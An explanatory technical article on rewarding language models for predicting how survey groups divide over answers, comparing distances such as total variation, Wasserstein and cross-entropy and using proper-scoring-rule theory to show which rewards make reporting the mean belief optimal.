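# Do distribution-matching rewards give a model an incentive to report its true beliefs about group opinion?

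## How a model is rewarded for matching a group's answers

A language model can stand in for survey respondents by predicting how members of a described group would divide over the answers to a question. Social scientists use such predictions to pilot questionnaires and simulate populations. Developers can use real survey answers to train a model to predict better. One way is to use a distribution-matching reward, which increases as the model's predicted distribution gets closer to the one a survey found. But a model rarely knows a group's opinion exactly, and the prediction that best expresses what it knows may not receive the highest reward.

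### One question through the training loop

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked respondents what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education for the sake of future generations. Of those who answered, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done at all. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses this question to illustrate OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew questions.

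Suppose a developer trains a model on this item. The prompt contains the question, the four options and the name of the group, and asks for percentages that add up to 100. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns a prompt into an output. The distribution it writes, say 44, 44, 8 and 4, is its report. A program computes the distance between the report and the observed shares, which are the fractions found in the survey sample, and returns a reward, such as the negative of that distance. The policy never sees the observed shares during this exchange. An optimizer uses only the reward to adjust the policy's parameters so that well-rewarded outputs become more probable.

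Whether a rollout is well rewarded depends on what it is compared with. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual method in recent work, samples several outputs, known as rollouts, for the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose a second rollout reports 44, 34, 8 and 14. Both rollouts put "top priority" about ten points too low, but the first adds the missing points to the neighbouring answer, while the second adds them to the answer at the opposite end of the scale.

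Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.10 for both reports, so neither beats the average and the update favours neither. The 1-Wasserstein distance counts both how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale it must travel. It is 0.10 for the first report and 0.30 for the second, so the update favours the first. The choice of formula therefore determines which errors the update penalizes, apart from any question of honesty.

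*SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a loop of this form for classification tasks with ambiguous labels. In each rollout, the model gives a percentage for each class, a parser turns the percentages into a distribution, and that distribution receives its own reward.

### Three ways to express a distribution

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared stated percentages with two other ways for a model to express a distribution. The first is to produce samples, so they asked the model for a string of 30 answers starting, for example, ABBBAABD. The second uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes anything. The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", rescaled to add up to one, form a distribution over the answers.

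The three ways give different results for the same model. The numbers below are total variation distances to the observed shares, averaged over three datasets and two prompt styles.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Answer-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

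All three models' token probabilities did worse than giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. Some of the error in the sampled strings is sampling noise, since 30 draws from the correct distribution would still miss it by 0.115 on average. The token probabilities don't have this noise. When Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip, the probabilities of "H" and "T" were badly off, while the stated percentages and the sampled strings came much closer.

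The mismatch persists in newer work. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. The model put probability 0.678 on heads, although it could name the family and parameters of most of the distributions in their tests. A reward that scores samples therefore trains something different from a reward that scores stated percentages, even if both use the same distance measure.

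Training on samples also requires extra steps, because a single answer is not a distribution. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a full training loop on OpinionQA in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*. They give the model one real respondent's region, age, party, income and other attributes, and prompt it to reason and then answer as that person. The model does this eight times for each respondent and question. The program then pools the answers for a group, such as all Republicans, keeps a running average of how often each answer appears, and compares it with the shares among actual Republicans.

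For questions whose answers have no natural order, each rollout's reward is the observed share of its answer minus the share the policy currently gives that answer. *MaD-RL* (2026) derives the same signed gap from a squared distance. On the education item, a policy that said "top priority" in 70% of its samples would receive 0.538 − 0.70, or about −0.16, for saying it again. Ma and colleagues combined their reward with one for correctly predicting the individual respondent's answer. Compared with training on individual accuracy alone, the combination brought the pooled answers 34.5% closer to the observed shares on training questions and 14.6% closer on new ones, at about the same accuracy. That result comes from one model on one dataset, and other designs have gone wrong. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a distribution-matching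 reward with two samples per question made a model converge on the majority answer.

Using token probabilities requires no sampling. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model by lowering the cross-entropy between the observed shares and the probabilities of the answer letters, a loss that penalizes the model for putting little probability on answers that many people gave. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 for the untrained model over the whole dataset and 0.13 for the trained model on test questions. On a larger collection of surveys, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports distances 32 to 46% lower than those of the best alternatives. Training here minimizes a loss, but using the negative of that loss as a reward would create the same incentives, so the same analysis applies.

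### Distances that began as measurements

The distances in these rewards came from attempts to measure whose opinions existing models reflect. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, assembled OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls of Americans. It holds 1,498 questions, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They chose the Wasserstein distance because most survey answers form a scale. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is nearer than one that says "not at all", and total variation cannot tell the two apart. Their alignment score averages the following quantity over questions, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $N$ the number of answers:

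$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

On the education item the two reports from the training loop would score 0.97 and 0.90.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each country, it computed the share of respondents who gave each answer. Its similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's. That distance is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch from information theory) from each distribution to the midpoint of the two. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers.

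Durmus and colleagues called their method "agnostic to the specific metric used", and later researchers have treated the choice of metric in much the same way. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, lists studies of model opinions that used Euclidean, Jensen–Shannon, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein measures, and defines the alignment score so that it accepts any distance. The original metric is still in use. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied it to stated percentages on World Values Survey questions, where GPT-5 averaged 0.86. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses it alongside total variation and calls both metrics standard.

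For measurement, the choice of distance formula usually matters little, because it doesn't affect either distribution and every one of these distances is zero exactly when the two agree. It matters more in training, because the policy's output moves towards whatever the formula rewards. Santurkar and colleagues had already described their metrics as probes, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They were worried about the social effects of matching a group's distribution, such as reproducing racist views or deepening polarization, and did not address the separate problem of an incentive to misreport.

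### Scoring rules that reward the truth

Statisticians worked on that second problem long before language models, largely on behalf of weather forecasters. A forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" never gets to see the 70%. It rains or it doesn't, and the payment has to depend on the forecast and on that single outcome. A scoring rule is a formula for such payments: $S(p, x)$ is the reward for forecasting the distribution $p$ when outcome $x$ occurs. Write $S(p, q)$ for the average reward when outcomes follow the distribution $q$. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the rule is proper if

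$$S(q,q) \ge S(p,q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$. Under a strictly proper rule a forecaster who believes $q$ expects to lose by announcing anything else. Under a rule that is merely proper, honesty is never worse than the alternatives, but some other forecast may tie with it.

The Brier score, from 1950, is the standard strictly proper example. With two options, let $p$ be the forecast probability of "yes". The forecaster pays a penalty of $2(1-p)^2$ if the answer is yes and $2p^2$ if it is no. When yes has probability $q$, the expected score is

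$$-2\left[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\right] = -2(p-q)^2 - 2q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero at $p = q$ and negative everywhere else, so the truthful forecast is the unique best one. The zero-one score, by contrast, is 1 if the option with the highest forecast probability occurs and 0 otherwise. If $q = 0.7$, every forecast above one half scores 0.7 on average, so forecasts of 0.51 and 1 do as well as 0.7. The zero-one score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

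Developers already train language models on rules from this family. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper rules as GRPO rewards for forecasts of real-world events. In theory, the same report is optimal under all of them, but their learning signals can differ when the optimizer uses only a few rollouts at a time. Propriety therefore doesn't determine how well training reaches that optimum.

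### What the policy believes and what it reports

A survey question involves more quantities than a rain forecast. The group shares are the true fractions of the whole group that hold each answer. The observed shares estimate them from a sample, which is sometimes small. Ma and colleagues include groups with as few as 50 responses to a question, and at that size, if the true share is 54%, the observed share will fall outside the range from 47% to 61% about a third of the time. The policy may also be unsure of the group shares. For example, it may have reason to think that a country is either strongly for a measure or fairly strongly against it, with little chance of anything in between. But its report is a single distribution over the answers, so it can't express a belief such as "the share in favor is probably 90%, otherwise 30%".

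The policy has to report one set of numbers even when it is uncertain about the group, so we need a convention for which set counts as truthful. The natural choice is the mean belief, which is the average of the group shares the policy considers possible, weighted by how likely it considers each. This is the policy's probability that a randomly chosen member of the group gives each answer. A pollster who thinks 90% is the most likely figure could defend 90% as an honest best guess, even if the mean is different. But someone who asks how a group's members divide and plans to use the answer as a probability needs the mean.

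"Belief" here need not imply much about the model's psychology. A policy might be unable to tell a hundred training questions apart, and so give the same report on all of them. If the share of the group saying yes is 0.9 on 60 of the questions and 0.3 on the other 40, training pushes that report towards the value with the highest average reward over the hundred. That average equals the expected reward of a policy that assigns probability 0.6 to a share of 0.9 and probability 0.4 to a share of 0.3.

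Each distance is zero when the report equals the target, so when the target is known, no report scores better than the target itself. If the target is uncertain, the best report is the one with the smallest average distance to the possible targets. That report can differ from one distance to another, and it can be far from the mean belief.

Two small cases are enough to test any reward for this, both with only the answers yes and no.

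**Example A.** In this example, 70% of the group says yes and the policy's estimate is exact, so the only uncertainty is which respondent will be drawn. The reward compares the policy's report with the answer of one randomly chosen respondent, which counts as either 100% yes or 100% no. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% yes, 0.50 for reporting 90% and 0.60 for reporting 100%.

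In **Example B**, the reward compares the report with a survey so large that sampling noise is negligible. The policy is uncertain about the survey's result, assigning probability 0.6 to a yes share of 0.9 and probability 0.4 to a share of 0.3. Its mean belief is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, although it assigns zero probability to a result of 0.66.

Example B has only two answers, so total variation is the absolute gap between the reported and observed shares of yes. A truthful report of 0.66, the mean, misses by 0.24 or 0.36, for an expected distance of 0.288. A report of 0.9 is exactly right with probability 0.6 and otherwise misses by 0.6, for an expected distance of 0.24, so a reward based on total variation favors the exaggerated report. A reward that penalizes the square of the gap favors the truthful report, which has an expected penalty of 0.086, compared with 0.144 for 0.9. This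 is because squaring belongs to a class of formulas under which the mean is always the best report.

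## When a distance between distributions rewards the truth

In Example B, the squared gap favored the truthful report and the absolute gap did not. The two penalties rank reports identically when the target is known, so the difference appears only when the policy has to average over possible targets. The explanation starts with scoring rules because they cover the simplest such average, which is over the possible answers of a single respondent.

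### A proper score is a tangent to a convex function

Let $q$ be the probability of yes on a yes-or-no question. Each report $p$ fixes one payment for yes and one for no. The report's expected reward $S(p,q)$ is therefore a straight line in $q$, running from the payment for no at $q=0$ to the payment for yes at $q=1$.

A truthful forecaster's average score is $G(q) = S(q,q)$. For the Brier score this is $-2q(1-q)$, a bowl-shaped curve that equals zero at $q=0$ and $q=1$. The line for a report of 0.9 touches the curve at $q=0.9$, where its height is −0.18 and its slope is 1.6. At $q=0.7$ the line is at −0.50 and the curve is at −0.42, which are the average penalties from Example A for reporting 90% and 70%. A tangent to a bowl-shaped curve never rises above it, so no report can have a better average score than the truthful one.

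Gneiting and Raftery prove that every proper rule works this way, for any number of answers. A scoring rule is proper if and only if there is a convex function $G$ (one that never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph) such that the reward when answer $i$ occurs is

$$S(p,i) = G(p) + G'_i(p) - \sum_j p_j\,G'_j(p).$$

Here $G'(p)$ is the gradient of $G$ at $p$ or, where $G$ has a kink, any slope that keeps the tangent below the function. The rule is strictly proper if and only if $G$ is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches. The theorem requires finite payments, with one exception: the reward may be minus infinity when an answer occurs that the report called impossible. Averaging the formula over answers drawn from $q$ gives the tangent at $p$, evaluated at $q$:

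$$S(p,q) = G(p) + \langle G'(p),\, q-p\rangle.$$

The bowl argument proves one direction. To prove the other, let $G(q)=S(q,q)$ for any proper rule. Because the rule is proper, $G(q)$ is the largest value that any of the lines $S(p,q)$ takes at $q$. $G$ is therefore the maximum of a family of straight lines, so it is convex. The line for $p$ touches $G$ at $p$, so it is a tangent there.

The theorem also explains ties. For the zero-one score with two answers, $G(q)$ is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, whose graph is a V. Every report above one half has the same line, the right arm of the V, so 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all earned the same in the earlier example.

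### The loss from misreporting

The score divergence is what a forecaster expects to lose by reporting $p$ when $q$ is true:

$$d(p,q) = S(q,q)-S(p,q) = G(q)-G(p)-\langle G'(p),\,q-p\rangle.$$

On the plot, it is the vertical gap at $q$ between the function and its tangent at $p$. Under the Brier score, the gap is 0.08 when the report is 0.9 and the truth is 0.7. With more than two answers, it is the sum of squared differences, $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$.

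When $G$ is smooth, this gap is a Bregman divergence. The standard notation, $B_G(q,p)$, puts the truth first and the report second, the reverse of the order in $d(p,q)$.

Any bounded, strictly convex $G$ yields a strictly proper rule, so developers have infinitely many to choose from. The best report is the same under all of them, but they penalize errors differently. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, write the one-dimensional Bregman divergence as an integral weighted by the second derivative of the convex function, so the penalty for an error of a given size is largest where that derivative is largest. With two answers, the Brier score's second derivative is 4 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, which equals $\log p_i$ when answer $i$ occurs, it is $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at one half and 21 at 5%. The logarithmic score therefore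 penalizes a small error about an opinion held by 5% of a group about five times as much as the same error about an even split.

### Comparing a report with k respondents

A survey reward compares the reported distribution with the shares of answers among many people, not with one person's answer. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) addresses the same problem with temperatures. For example, a modeler might compare a climate model's distribution of yearly maximum temperatures at one place with thirty observed maxima. The modeler wants a distance between the two that doesn't reward a distorted model.

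Let $\hat q_k$ be the shares observed among $k$ respondents whose answers are independent draws from $q$. A divergence $d$ is $k$-proper if

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(q,\hat q_k) \le \mathbb{E}\,d(p,\hat q_k)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

so that a forecaster who knows $q$ can do no better than to report it. The divergence is asymptotically proper if the inequality holds between the limits of the two sides as $k$ grows without bound.

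Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that every score divergence is $k$-proper for every $k$. In the reward convention used here, the proof has three steps.

1. By definition, $d(p,\hat q_k) = S(\hat q_k,\hat q_k) - S(p,\hat q_k)$. The report $p$ appears only in the last term.
2. That term is an average over the people in the sample: $S(p,\hat q_k) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k S(p,x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the answer of respondent $i$.
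3. Each answer has the distribution $q$, so each $S(p,x_i)$ has the expected value $S(p,q)$, and so does their average.

Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(p,\hat q_k) = \mathbb{E}\,S(\hat q_k,\hat q_k) - S(p,q).$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $S(p,q)$ is largest. For a proper rule, this happens at $p=q$, and for a strictly proper rule, it happens only there.

Subtracting the formula's value at $p = q$ shows that misreporting lowers the expected reward by $d(p,q)$, whatever the size of the survey. A small survey makes the reward noisier but doesn't change the best report. Because $S(\hat q_k,\hat q_k)$ is the same for every rollout on a given prompt, it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average reward, so a developer can use either the score or its divergence and get the same update.

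### From known shares to uncertain beliefs

So far the forecaster has known $q$, but the policy in Example B is uncertain whether the yes share is 0.9 or 0.3. Under its beliefs, the respondents' answers are not independent. The first respondent says yes with probability 0.66, but a yes makes a share of 0.9 more likely and so raises the probability of a second yes to 0.79.

This dependence doesn't affect the result, because step 3 used only the distribution of each individual answer. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that their inequality holds for identically distributed observations "with or without an assumption of independence". Before the survey, every respondent has the same 0.66 probability of saying yes, so the best report is the mean belief, 0.66, whatever the sample size.

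A second derivation works with the observed shares directly and doesn't mention respondents. Let $o$ be the observed shares, which are random as far as the policy is concerned, and let $m$ be their mean under its beliefs. If the survey samples the group without bias, $m$ is the mean belief. For a Bregman divergence built from a convex function $\phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,B_\phi(o,p) = \mathbb{E}\,B_\phi(o,m) + B_\phi(m,p).$$

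Dytso, Fauß and Poor (2020), in *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss*, list this identity among the basic properties of Bregman losses. To check it, write out $B_\phi(o,p)-B_\phi(o,m)$. The terms $\phi(o)$ cancel. The term $\langle\nabla\phi(m),\,o-m\rangle$ averages to zero, since $m$ is the mean of $o$, and $\langle\nabla\phi(p),\,o-p\rangle$ averages to $\langle\nabla\phi(p),\,m-p\rangle$. What remains is

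$$\phi(m)-\phi(p)-\langle\nabla\phi(p),\,m-p\rangle = B_\phi(m,p).$$

Only $B_\phi(m,p)$ depends on the report. It is never negative, and for a strictly convex $\phi$ it is zero only at $p=m$. In Example B with the squared gap, the unavoidable part is 0.0864. Reporting 0.9 adds $(0.9-0.66)^2 = 0.0576$, giving the total of 0.144 found earlier.

### Why only Bregman losses do this

For a question with two answers, Bregman divergences are the only smooth losses that reward reporting the mean. Suppose the survey will find a yes share of $a$ with probability $w$, and $b$ otherwise. At the best report, the slopes of the loss for $a$ and $b$, taken with respect to the report and weighted by probability, sum to zero. The mean $m$ satisfies $w(m-a)+(1-w)(m-b)=0$. These two conditions give the same report for every $a$, $b$ and $w$ only if the slope is proportional to the gap between the report and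 the survey result. The factor of proportionality may depend on the report but not on the survey result. Integrating this slope, starting from zero loss at a perfect match, gives a Bregman divergence whose $\phi$ has that factor as its second derivative.

The absolute gap fails because moving the report a given distance toward a result shrinks the gap by the same amount, however far away the result is. In Example B, each step toward 0.9 shrinks the gap with probability 0.6 and widens it equally with probability 0.4, so the expected gap keeps falling until the report reaches 0.9.

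The full theorem goes back to Leonard Savage in 1971, and Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives its conditions. The loss must be non-negative, zero at a perfect match, and continuous in the report, and its slope in the report must exist and be continuous wherever report and result differ. Under these conditions, the mean is a best report for every belief over a bounded range if and only if the loss is a Bregman divergence. This covers questions with two answers, where a single number describes the shares. Dytso and colleagues state a version for beliefs over all real vectors, assuming continuous second derivatives and a unique best report. Shares have to be non-negative and add up to one, but the slope argument still applies to them if the loss is smooth in the report, because the slopes can average to zero at the mean under every belief only if they are linear in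 the observed shares.

The condition has to be checked for every belief. If the policy in Example B instead considered 0.9 and 0.3 equally likely, total variation would give the same expected distance, 0.30, for every report from 0.3 to 0.9, including the truthful 0.6. Someone who checked only this belief would wrongly conclude that total variation never favors a false report over the truthful one.

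In a simulation by Gneiting, an informed forecaster scored no better than an uninformed one when the loss didn't match the quantity reported. One forecaster knew the process that generated a volatile asset price and reported the exact mean every day. The other reported 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.97 and the constant one 0.96. Absolute error rewards reporting the median, and the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half the mean. The informed forecaster did better on squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61.

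### The observed shares come first

Bregman divergences are usually not symmetric, so the result about the mean holds for one order of the arguments only. The logarithmic score is the case where this is easiest to get wrong. Its score divergence follows directly from the definition:

$$d(p,q) = \sum_i q_i\log q_i - \sum_i q_i\log p_i = \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. In a survey reward, the observed shares replace $q$, so the proper form is KL(observed ‖ report), which weights each log ratio by the observed share.

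The preprint by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prints the opposite order. They write $d(F,G)$ with the prediction $F$ first and define the score divergence as $s(F,G)-s(G,G)$, where $s$ is a penalty. For the logarithmic score, that gives $\sum_i g_i\log(g_i/f_i)$, but their equation 10 has $\sum_i f_i\log(f_i/g_i)$, which they call a score divergence and hence $k$-proper. The theorem is sound, but the printed formula doesn't satisfy it. Gneiting and Raftery have the correct order, as do Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Waghmare and Ziegel also warn that authors differ on the order of the arguments and on whether to maximize or minimize.

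Copying the printed formula into a reward would change what the policy learns. When the random quantity is in the second slot, the best report is the point where the gradient of $\phi$ equals the average of the gradients at the possible results, rather than the mean of those results. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) treats the two slots as separate cases in its lemma. For squared distance, the gradient is linear, so both orders lead to the mean. For Kullback–Leibler divergence with two answers, the reversed order averages the log-odds, $\log(o/(1-o))$. In Example B, that gives a best report of 0.73, although the mean belief is 0.66.

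The reversed formula divides by the observed share of each answer. With a single respondent, that share is zero for every answer the respondent didn't choose, so the penalty is infinite unless the report puts all its probability on the chosen answer.

### Quick tests for a proposed distance

A developer can check whether a symmetric distance could be a score divergence without searching for a matching $G$, by using a necessary condition from Savage that Gneiting and Raftery report. With two answers, a symmetric distance can be a score divergence only if it is a linear function of $(p-q)^2$. Since a divergence is zero when $p=q$, it must be a constant multiple of the squared gap. Equal gaps must therefore receive the same penalty wherever they fall between 0 and 1.

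The absolute gap clearly fails. Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance behind the GlobalOpinionQA similarity score, also fails, because it is about seven times as large between yes shares of 0 and 0.1 as between 0.5 and 0.6, and the two values would have to be equal. The distance itself fails too, because taking the square root shrinks that ratio but doesn't bring it to one.

Waghmare and Ziegel extend the test beyond two answers. Under a continuity condition, a score divergence is symmetric exactly when it comes from a kernel score. To build one, start with a number $h(i,j)$ that says how dissimilar answers $i$ and $j$ are. The divergence is then

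$$d(p,q) = -\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} h(i,j)\,(p_i-q_i)(p_j-q_j),$$

where $h$ has to be such that the result is never negative. Symmetry thus forces a formula that is quadratic in the differences between shares. It still leaves room for ordered answers, because $h$ can grow with the number of steps between them.

They also give a test for $f$-divergences, a large family of distances built from the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each answer. Total variation and Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, are $f$-divergences. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only $f$-divergence that corresponds to a proper score.

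A distance that fails to reward the truth might be repairable. With two answers, squaring the absolute gap is enough. In 1985, Robert Nau asked when such a repair exists, requiring only that some proper scoring rule rank reports in the same order as the distance. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Nau's result rules out a repair for three distances between distributions with densities: the $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of absolute differences, or twice the total variation), the $\ell_\infty$ distance (the largest single difference) and the Hellinger distance.

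Survey answers are categories and have no densities in the ordinary sense, but a question with three possible answers is enough to show the same thing for total variation. Let report A be 50, 30 and 20%, and report B be 20, 40 and 40%.

| Observed shares (%) | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 0, 60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30, 50, 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 35, 25, 40 (halfway between them) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

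A scoring rule with the same ranking as total variation would have to give A and B equal expected rewards in the first two rows. Expected reward is linear in the true shares, so A and B would also tie halfway between those rows, but total variation ranks B higher there. Applying an increasing function to the distance, such as squaring it or taking its logarithm, doesn't change the ranking, so with three or more answers no such function can turn total variation into a score divergence.

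### Rewards under which the truth only ties

Properness is a weak requirement on its own. A reward that is the same for every report is proper, since a true report scores no worse than any other. Under more plausible rewards, some false reports can still score as well as the truth.

Suppose a developer numbers the answers to an ordered question from 1 to 4 and penalizes the squared difference between the report's average answer and the survey's. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call this the mean value divergence and show that it is $k$-proper for every $k$. This holds because of a more general result. Gneiting proves that a loss that rewards the right value of a summary such as the mean becomes a proper scoring rule when applied to that summary of the reported distribution.

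The true distribution therefore gets the best possible reward, but so does every other distribution with the same average. On the education item from the previous section, the average answer is 1.62, with "top priority" scored as 1 and "should not be done" as 4. A report of 79.3% "top priority" and 20.7% "should not be done" has the same average. Only 3.9% of people in the survey answered "should not be done", so this report greatly overstates that share but gets the same reward as the truth. The reward would not move a policy from this report back toward the truth, and the rest of the training objective would determine which of the tied reports the policy gives. This problem does not arise when there are only two possible answers, because the average then determines the whole distribution.

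### Why a larger survey does not settle the matter

Asymptotic properness allows a distance to favor an untruthful report with fifty respondents, as long as that advantage vanishes as the sample grows. This condition is very easy to meet. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that a divergence is asymptotically proper whenever $d(q,\hat q_k)$ stays bounded and shrinks to zero, with probability one, as the sample grows. The expected distance from the truthful report then tends to zero, the lowest value a distance can take. Total variation, Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon distance all qualify.

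Thorarinsdottir and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on this property, because it is hard to know whether a given sample is large enough for it to apply. A more basic objection for predictions of group opinion is that the definition assumes a forecaster who knows $q$. Sampling error is then the only source of uncertainty, and a larger sample removes it. The policy in Example B is unsure of $q$ itself. As the survey grows, the observed shares settle at 0.9 or at 0.3, but the policy can't tell which when it writes its report. Even in that limit, a report of 0.9 has a better expected score under total variation than the truthful 0.66, although total variation is asymptotically proper.

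The definition of $k$-proper also assumes that $q$ is known. But the proof for score divergences still applies when the policy is uncertain about $q$, because it requires only that each respondent, taken alone, answers according to the mean belief.

If a policy had memorized the shares for every training question, any of these distances would reward the right report. But developers want predictions for questions that no one has asked yet, and for those the policy has only the wording and the description of the group. Interviewing more people afterwards gives it no more information when it makes its report. The same problem arises in training with the hundred indistinguishable questions described earlier, where a total variation reward would push the policy's shared answer to 0.9 even if the surveys had interviewed every member of the group.

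## Rewards under which the true belief scores best

Several Bregman divergences suit survey answers. Under all the rewards below, the best report is 0.70 in Example A and 0.66 in Example B. The rewards differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors, so the choice between them depends on which errors matter for the question.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score averaged over respondents. If $o_i$ is the observed share of answer $i$ and $p_i$ the reported share, the penalty is

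$$-\sum_i o_i\log p_i.$$

This differs from $\mathrm{KL}(\text{observed}\,\|\,\text{report})$, often called forward KL, only by a term that doesn't depend on the report.

Averaging the penalty over the surveys the policy considers possible shows that the best report is the mean belief. The average replaces each $o_i$ with its mean $m_i$. Moving a small amount of probability from answer $i$ to answer $j$ then changes the average penalty at the rate $m_i/p_i - m_j/p_j$. At the best report no such move lowers the penalty, so $m_i/p_i$ is the same for every answer. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the ratio is one and $p_i = m_i$. In Example B the condition is $0.66/p = 0.34/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.66$.

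The penalty has no upper limit. On the education item, a report of 0% for "should not be done" gets an infinite penalty, because 3.9% of respondents gave that answer. Training on answer-token probabilities is still stable, because they are never exactly zero and the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw score for an answer is the reported share minus the observed share, which never exceeds one in size. But a model that states percentages can write "0%". If one GRPO rollout does so, its reward and the average for the prompt are both minus infinity, and the rollouts can no longer be compared.

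Setting a minimum percentage, the obvious way to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, can undo the incentive to report true beliefs. If the program replaces any percentage below 1% with 1% before taking the logarithm, a policy that believes 2% of the group holds some answer can report 0%, get credit for 1%, and move the two percentage points to the other answers. This lowers its expected penalty by about 0.006. Reporting 0% has this advantage for any answer that the policy believes has a share below about 2.7%. Rescaling the floored percentages to add up to 100 again removes the advantage for every belief in which all shares are above the floor.

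Cross-entropy is the only proper reward whose value for a single respondent depends solely on the probability of the answer that person gave. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem that every rule that is both proper and local in this sense is a version of the logarithmic score. This property makes it possible to train language models on text with cross-entropy, because computing it doesn't require the probabilities of all the sentences that could have appeared instead.

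### Paying people to predict a group

Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposed scoring human respondents by the same rule. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what fraction of respondents will give each answer. If $\bar x_k$ is the fraction that gives answer $k$ and $y_k$ the respondent's prediction, the prediction earns

$$\sum_k \bar x_k \log\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k},$$

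which is the negative of KL(observed ‖ report). The respondent is in the same position as the policy, having to state one distribution while unsure how the group divides. Someone with the beliefs of Example B would expect to lose 0.202 by predicting 66% yes and 0.413 by predicting 90%.

The other part of Prelec's score rewards respondents whose own answer turns out to be more common than people collectively predicted. Honesty about one's own answer is then an equilibrium, meaning that it pays if the others are honest too, and the proof assumes a large sample and a shared prior. The prediction score needs much less. Whatever the others do, the best prediction is the mean belief about the answers they will give. (If they lie, that is a prediction of their lies.)

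### The Brier divergence

The Brier divergence, $\sum_i (o_i-p_i)^2$, is squared Euclidean distance. By the Bregman identity from the previous section, the expected penalty is the variance of the observed shares plus the squared distance between the report and the mean belief. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) works through the case of a single number.

The Brier divergence never exceeds 2, so reporting 0% for an answer that some people gave can't bring an unlimited penalty, and the program needs no floor on the reported percentages. But errors on rare answers barely change the penalty. An otherwise exact report that moves the 3.9% who said "should not be done" into "top priority" gets a penalty of only 0.003. Shao and colleagues give a more extreme example with 100 possible labels, in which the true distribution puts about 90% on one label and 0.1% on each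 of the others. A forecast of 100% for the main label gets a Brier score of 0.802, close to the 0.812 for the true distribution, but its logarithmic score is minus infinity. Someone using the model to estimate the size of small minorities therefore has a good reason to prefer cross-entropy.

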